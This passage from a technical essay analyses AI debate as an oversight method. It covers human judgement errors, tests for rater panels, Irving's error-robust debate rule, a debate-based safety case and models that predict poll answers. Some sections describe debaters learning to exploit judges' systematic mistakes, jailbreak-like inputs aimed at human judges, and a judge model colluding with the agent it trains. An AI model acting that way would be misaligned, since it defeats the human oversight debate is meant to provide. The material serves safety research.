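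The pull may be toward a point other than one half. *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements* (Tee, Sundh et al., 2024) reports five experiments in which people judged the probabilities of dice rolls. Their estimates leaned low, and they varied most below one half, whether most of the probabilities in the experiment were high or low. If the pull is toward 0.3 and the average report is 0.8p + 0.06, a probability of 0.9 is reported as 0.78 on average. Correcting for a symmetric pull with d = 0.1 then gives 0.85 instead of 0.9. The designer would need to estimate both the strength of the pull and the point it is toward.

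Rescaling is reasonable when people's average reported probability rises in a straight line with the underlying probability, and that line is the same for the test questions and the debate questions. The second condition is harder to check. People may calculate the odds of a dice roll but rely on memory to judge a study's methods.

### A test to run before trusting a panel

A designer who wants to use people's stated probabilities could start by asking 100 panel members 120 short questions each. Zhu and colleagues collected that many answers from each student in half an hour, though questions about research papers would take much longer. The numbers below are a proposal based on a scatter of 14 points, not an established standard.

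| Questions | Answers per person | What to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, asked twice in the same words | 40 | Scatter between the two answers |
| The same 20 claims, reworded | 20 | Average shift for each claim |
| The same 20 claims, negated | 20 | Claim plus negation, minus 1 |
| 10 of the claims, each split into two exclusive cases | 20 | Sum of the cases, minus the whole |
| 20 pictures with a known share of red dots | 20 | Line relating average answers to true shares |

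The claims should resemble those in the planned debates and range from unlikely to nearly certain. The two identical versions of a claim should be several days apart, so that people can't repeat a remembered number. Each person should get the questions in a different random order, so that the designer can compare answers to a claim when it appears early and when it appears late. Everyone should answer on the same scale from 0 to 100.

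In a debate, the side that writes the claims gains from a favourable answer, so a test that used only neutral paraphrases would underestimate how much wording can shift people's probabilities. Half of the rewordings should therefore come from people or models told to push the answer as far as possible without changing the meaning.

Each person's scatter is the square root of half the average squared difference between their answers to the two identical versions. With 20 pairs, this estimate is accurate to within about 16 percent. The designer can also plot the variance of answers against μ(1 − μ), and the slope of the plot estimates 1/N. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* proposes estimating the number of mental instances from this kind of variation.

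Steadiness alone is a poor reason to keep a panel member. Costello and Watts excluded one person who answered 100 to all but four questions and another who answered 0 to all but two. Both would do very well on the repeated questions but fail the picture test, because their answers wouldn't rise with the share of red dots.

The split claims can be used to estimate d without knowing the right answers. With 1,000 comparisons across the panel, the standard error is about 0.8 points, if people are equally noisy on whole claims and on parts. For a single person, it is about 8 points, which is too large for correcting individuals separately. The splits could still help in choosing raters. In *Surprisingly Rational*, people who were noisier by this measure made more conjunction errors (a correlation of 0.57). *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* reports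 that more consistent people were more accurate, although earlier studies generally found no such link.

The designer can use the negated claims to detect a lopsided pull. If the pull is symmetric, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1 on average, even if d is large, because the two errors cancel. In the example of a pull toward 0.3, they would add up to 0.92. If the sums differ clearly from 1, or if the answers about the pictures don't follow a straight line, the designer shouldn't use the symmetric correction.

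The decision to stop should depend on how much error the plan can tolerate. For each claim, the designer adds up the pull that remains after any correction, the largest shift from rewording or order, and two standard errors. The designer then simulates the plan with all probabilities off by the largest of these totals, in whichever direction does the most damage. If this can change the conclusion, the protocol shouldn't go ahead with this panel.

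Suppose 2 points of pull remain, the worst rewording shifts answers by 4 points, and uncertainty adds another 4 (with 100 people, the standard error of a shift in one claim is about 2 points). The majority vote of 101 judgements at 0.75 can withstand this 10-point total, so the designer could proceed. With the same panel, the chain of 100 certain judgements would almost always fail, so the designer should stop.

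This test can't confirm that people's probabilities are steady enough for the general theorem, which has a tolerance of 1/600. Measuring the effect of even one rewording that precisely, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 54,000 people. A designer who relies on that theorem should keep asking raters for yes-or-no answers.

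## Handling errors that more judges do not remove

Polling more people measures more exactly how often they say yes, but this doesn't help if most of them are wrong. Suppose the right answer to a question is no, but 60 percent of raters would say yes. The majority of 11 raters would be wrong 75 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 raters 98 percent of the time. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest prover must report 0.6 for this question. A poll would confirm the report, and the computation would continue with an answer that is more likely wrong than right.

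The theorem still holds in this case because it only guarantees that the debate matches what the computation would output with the raters' answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that random answers only partly address human fallibility, and ask whether debate could also work when the oracle is wrong on some subset of questions. They suggest two versions of this problem, one where the errors fall on an arbitrary subset of limited size and one where they fall on a subset picked at random.

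Random errors are easier to handle than arbitrary ones, because they are unlikely to affect exactly the questions that decide the conclusion. Chen and colleagues' notion of ε-robustness helps a little with arbitrary errors. If a computation is ε-robust, wrong answers to at most a fraction ε of its questions can't change its output. But the designer would still have to show that people are wrong that rarely on the particular questions used in the computation.

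### How many raters a panel is worth

Some shared errors change from one poll to the next. All the raters may have read the same badly worded summary, for example, or seen the same news story that week. Suppose m answers each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation c. Their sum has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms of size cσ², so the variance of their average is

σ²/m · (1 + (m − 1)c).

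The average of n independent answers has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally precise:

n = m / (1 + (m − 1)c).

With 1,000 raters and a correlation of 0.02, this is 1,000/20.98, or about 48. However large the panel, n can't exceed 1/c.

| Raters | c = 0.001 | c = 0.02 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 34 | 9 |
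| 1,000 | 500 | 48 | 10 |
| 20 million | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |

Small influences shared by the whole panel are enough to produce a correlation of 0.02. If the usual answer frequency is 0.75, they typically move it up or down by about 6 percentage points.

Such a shift ruins the poll of 20 million raters that the general theorem needs at K = 1, because the prover loses if its forecast is off by 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points. If the shared shifts follow a normal distribution, an honest prover that correctly reports the long-run frequency of 0.75 would lose about 98 percent of disputes. To match the accuracy of even 184 independent answers, which is ±0.1, a poll needs c to be below about 0.0054.

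A designer can reduce this kind of error by varying whatever the raters have in common. Suppose the correlation comes from the wording of the question, and ten groups of 100 raters each read a different, independently written version. Each group is then worth about 34 independent answers, and the whole panel is worth about 336 instead of 48.

This doesn't help with a mistake that people make under every wording and on every occasion. The formula describes how far a poll's result scatters around its long-run average, so c can be zero even if that average is badly wrong.

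### When debaters choose the questions

A low average error rate can also be misleading. Suppose people misjudge 1 percent of the questions in some field, and a dishonest prover can rest its case on any one of 500 subclaims. If the errors are independent, the chance that people misjudge at least one of the subclaims is over 99 percent. The prover still has to find one that they misjudge in its favour, but training rewards whatever wins, so it can learn which kinds of question mislead judges even if nobody intends this.

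The damage depends on how much the debaters change the mix of questions. If no question comes up more than w times as often in debates as in the designer's test, an error rate of ε in the test can rise to at most wε in debates. With w = 50, an error rate of 1 percent could rise to 50 percent.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a change to the rules of debate that would protect it against a limited number of shared errors. He models the human judge as a map

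H: X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y the set of answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over those answers. For a yes/no question, H(x) amounts to the answer frequency.

Theories of debate usually assume that some computation, too expensive to run in full, would give a safe answer if it could consult H throughout. Irving considers this a lot to ask. The computation would have to collect enough answers to see through the noise, and also find different questions to ask wherever people are systematically wrong. He prefers to start with a computation that is safe only if people make no errors, or perhaps only random ones, and to add an assumption he calls G:

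H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ.

The designer doesn't need to know which questions these are. Irving leaves it to other methods to handle errors whose location is known. He doesn't define what it means for a distribution of answers to be wrong, but for a yes/no question it most naturally means that most people would give the wrong answer.

In the debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob also chooses a classifier R, which marks some questions for rejection, under two rules:

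- If the debate puts a marked question to H, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes.
- R can mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

Irving says that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to errors on an ε-fraction of questions.

This protects against shared error. Suppose Alice's statement is false, but people wrongly say yes to a few questions that support it. If G holds, an honest Bob can mark all the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers. But when Alice's statement is true, a dishonest Bob can use the same power to overwrite correct answers, so the protocol gains safety at the expense of rejecting some true claims.

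The majority vote of 101 judgements shows how wide a margin an honest Alice needs in the correct answers. Suppose 75 of them are yes and 26 are no, and μ weights all 101 questions equally. Judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were wrong 12 percent of the time, so let ε be 0.12. People may then be wrong on 12 questions, and Bob may overwrite another 12. If all 24 changes turn a yes into a no, 51 yes answers remain and Alice still wins. If the correct answers had been 74 yes and 27 no, she could have lost.

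An honest Alice may need an argument that can withstand twice the assumed error rate, because Bob's changes add to people's own mistakes. A chain in which every answer must be yes fails if even one answer is wrong.

### Which questions the error rate covers

The result depends heavily on μ. If μ instead covers a million equally likely questions, even an ε of 0.001 lets Bob overwrite 1,000 answers. He could then reverse all 101 judgements in the example and defeat any argument that relied only on them.

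Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, made a similar point with an analogy in which an oracle that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop replaces the human judge, and μ is uniform over programs. The answers that bear on one program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite them all. Alice can win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply didn't address it. The analogy seems relevant to any narrow technical question whose evidence makes up a small part of μ.

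A narrower μ gives Bob fewer questions to choose from, but people then have to be reliable on that narrow set. Irving distinguishes between a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, and the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters end up putting to judges. Debaters might concentrate on strange questions, nearly all of them from the small fraction that people get wrong. A low error rate on the natural distribution therefore isn't enough for safety.

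A designer can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters. But G is still an assumption for this distribution, which can also change when further training changes the debaters. An error rate measured early in training may therefore not apply later.

The protocol also needs a practical way to represent Bob's classifier, which is far too large to write down. Irving proposes saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the question under debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether to reject a given question, and Cliff returns to the saved state after each answer, as the prover does in Guan and colleagues' protocol. Asking Cliff about questions sampled from μ shows whether he rejects too many. About 3,000 samples can distinguish a rejection rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent fairly reliably, and the sampling takes no human time.

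Cliff has to work out in advance which answers Bob will need to reject, which Irving acknowledges could be very hard. Building Cliff up gradually during the debate might help, but the same question can come up in different branches of an argument, so there is no simple way to divide the allowance between them. If the debaters have limited computing power, the protocol can account only for sets of errors they can describe efficiently. Irving thinks it may still be possible to prove something useful in that case, but he isn't confident.

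An honest Bob must also know where people go wrong. If Bob has the same blind spot as the judges, he won't mark the questions it affects.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the proposal needed a much more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or being manipulated, and their skills vary. Some of these causes produce mostly random errors, while manipulation can produce errors in a direction the debater chooses. A single ε doesn't distinguish between these kinds of error. That doesn't matter for the protocol if ε is a true upper limit, but a designer would need the distinction to predict when errors will exceed that limit.

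### Measuring the error rate without an answer key

Dai also asked how anyone could set ε. Irving wants an assumption that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no known right answers to compare people's answers with.

Irving offered two options in reply. In some cases, a designer can spend more to get more accurate answers, for example from teams with more expertise and time. Comparing ordinary judges with such teams would give some information about ε if the designer knows μ, though Irving says μ is hard to know. Otherwise, the designer can raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing", but expected to need it for several safety settings.

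The comparison with better-resourced teams can show that judges are less reliable than a designer had hoped, but it can't rule out errors that the teams share. Suppose ordinary judges and expert teams disagree on 3 of 300 questions, and the experts are right each time. The judges' measured error rate is 1 percent. If both groups give the same wrong answer on another 6 questions, the judges' true error rate is 3 percent, but the comparison doesn't detect those 6 errors.

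Irving's other option finds the largest number of errors that the system can tolerate while remaining useful. People may make more errors than that, in which case a designer following this method would unknowingly set ε too low.

### The assumption in a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a complete argument for safety depends on this. It outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The system here is a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and was trained with a method like prover-estimator debate.

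One of its main assumptions is "good human input". Human judgements, or a model's simulation of them, must "sufficiently reliably reward correct answers" over the relevant distribution of questions. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to wash out over the course of training, so they worry only about systematic ones. They divide the assumption into two claims:

- The systematic error of the human judgements, compared with reality, is limited.
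- The systematic error of the simulated judge, compared with the human judgements, is limited.

For the claim about people, they propose trial debates in subjects like mathematics, where the right answers are known, but note that the results may not carry over to other subjects. Where nobody can check the answers, researchers could look for known biases, but this would miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how low the systematic error has to be. For the claim about the simulated judge, they mainly worry that the model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent in training. They suggest arguing that the judge model isn't capable of this, since it needn't be superhuman.

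The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements, which probably removes some moral and emotional bias. Buhl and colleagues still expect reasoning failures and other cognitive biases. They consider good human input one of the hardest parts of the case and don't claim to have established it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also published the sketch as a forum post, and Dai warned in the comments that debate could confront judges with kinds of questions they had never considered. Judges might give confused answers, or need a great deal of slow philosophical reasoning to answer well. A debater might also find unusual inputs that work on people the way a jailbreak works on a language model. Dai pointed out that this could happen during training, before anyone used the system.

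Irving broadly agreed. He wanted protocols that report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from those on which people are reliable. He conceded that such a protocol won't be competitive if most useful questions are of that kind. He also suggested writing formal specifications for parts of a subject, checking them with ordinary human judgement, and then relying less on people in the next stage.

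Dai doubted that this would work in philosophy, where proposals that looked right have later turned out to be flawed. Irving compared such theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but still useful within known limits. Debaters could argue that a question falls outside the limits of a theory, even if people can't yet understand the better theory. People would then get no answer to some questions that the AI systems could answer, but Irving thought this might be acceptable.

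### Models that predict how people would answer

Large panels are too expensive to use in every debate, so a designer may want to train a model to predict how people would answer. To serve as a stochastic oracle, the model has to predict the whole distribution of answers, not just the most common one. A standard measure of its error is the total variation distance,

½ Σ |p_i − q_i|,

where p_i is the share of people who choose answer i and q_i is the model's prediction. For a yes/no question, this is simply the error in the answer frequency. If 75 percent of people say yes and the model predicts 61 percent, the distance is 0.14.

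In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested models on 59 economics questions that the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2019, each with four possible answers. They averaged the errors over the general public and six groups, such as Republicans and people with higher incomes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest average error, 0.142, compared with 0.271 for giving all four answers equal probability.

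How the researchers asked the models made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 stated the percentages directly. With six smaller models, the researchers also generated many interview answers and counted them, as if polling people. For Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, the error was 0.185 when it stated percentages and 0.427 when the researchers counted its answers. Its simulated respondents were too similar to one another. Another model sorted the interview answers into the four categories, which may have added some error.

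Replacing 20 million raters with 20 million samples from a chat model may give a worse estimate than a single direct question about the percentages. Base models, which haven't had the later training that turns them into chat assistants, simulated respondents more accurately, with errors between 0.248 and 0.274. But that is only about as good as giving every answer equal probability.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, covered a wider range of tasks. They combined 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and judgements about language, and tested 45 models. Their score is

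100 · (1 − model's error / average error of equal probabilities),

so 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than equal probabilities. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Giving models more time to reason didn't improve their predictions in any meaningful way.

Models did best on ordinary survey questions and worse on choices and moral dilemmas. They may therefore do worse than the Pew result when predicting judgements about scientific studies. But larger models scored higher, and scores correlated strongly with performance on a test of knowledge and reasoning, so newer models may predict better.

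Hu and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly agreed, but lowered it where they were divided. The benefit disappeared when the normalised entropy, a measure of disagreement from 0 to 1, reached about 0.8, which is roughly a 76 to 24 split on a yes/no question. Predicting how often people give each answer matters most on divided questions, because the majority answer leaves out a large minority.

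Models trained on the raters' own past answers may predict new answers only somewhat better than a simple baseline. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted how annotators would label short texts. In one dataset, annotators judged whether social media replies in nine languages were ironic. The best system's prediction of how often they answered yes was off by 0.21 on average (half its reported Manhattan distance of 0.422), compared with 0.26 for always predicting the most frequent distribution in the training data.

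Some of that error comes from the small number of annotators, about five per text. If 70 percent of a large population would call a reply ironic, even a perfect prediction of 0.7 differs from the share among five annotators by 0.17 on average. The competition tested only annotators whose earlier labels were in the training data, so it doesn't show how well the systems would predict new annotators.

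*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found that GPT-5's labels for speeches differed more from people's labels than the labels from different groups of people differed from each other. The distances were 0.33 and 0.19 for broad categories, and 0.57 and 0.45 for finer ones.

| Task | Predictor | Error | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic opinions, four answers | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.14 | Equal probabilities: 0.27 |
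| Irony, yes or no | Best trained system | 0.21 | Most frequent distribution: 0.26 |
| Speeches on migration, broad categories | GPT-5 | 0.33 | People compared with people: 0.19 |

Training a model specifically to predict survey results can reduce the error. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), a control version of this training lowered a small model's error on the World Values Survey from 0.098 to 0.082. These figures use a different measure, the earth mover's distance, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

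### What these errors would do in a debate

An error of 0.142 is about 85 times the tolerance of 1/600 that doubly-efficient debate requires at K = 1, and it also exceeds the looser tolerance of 0.1. This error is an average, but the K-Lipschitz condition depends on the largest error on any question, which must be at least as large as the average.

Some plans could work despite these errors. In the majority vote of 101 judgements with frequencies of 0.75, lowering every frequency by 0.142 leaves the probability of a yes majority at about 99 percent. A designer could use a predictive model for a plan like this, as long as the errors on the plan's questions are no larger than 0.142.

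The more serious problem is that a model makes the same errors in every debate it judges. Suppose human raters have a 1 percent chance of being wrong on any question, at random. A debater that makes the same false claim in 1,000 debates, each with a new rater, will win about 10 of them. If a model is instead always wrong on a fixed 1 percent of questions, a debater that has learned one of those questions can win all 1,000 debates about it. Both judges are 99 percent accurate on average, but training against the model rewards the debater for finding its mistakes.

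Repeating the debate doesn't help, because the model gives the same wrong verdict each time. Using several models helps less when their errors are correlated. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which compared models with human experts in security surveys, found that random variation in the models' outputs couldn't explain why their answers differed from the experts'. The models also produced broadly similar distributions to one another. In the study of migration speeches, a combination of models had an error of 0.32 for broad categories, hardly better than GPT-5's 0.33. If the errors of five models have a correlation of 0.6, the formula for effective sample size gives the equivalent of about 1.5 independent models.

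The problem is worse if the debaters and the verifier use the same predictive model. The prover's forecast and the opponent's estimate would both match the result of the verifier's simulated poll exactly. All three numbers could be 14 points away from what people would say, and no dispute would reveal the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this during training because their verifier asks actual people.

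A designer who can't do that in every dispute could check a random sample of the model's judgements against fresh human answers. The sample should come from questions that the debaters actually raise. With 1,000 questions and one rater for each, the designer can estimate the model's average lean to within about 3 points. But a model that is 14 points too high on half the questions and 14 points too low on the rest would appear to have no lean. Finding errors on individual questions takes many raters per question. This check addresses only the simulated judge's errors, since it treats people's answers as correct.
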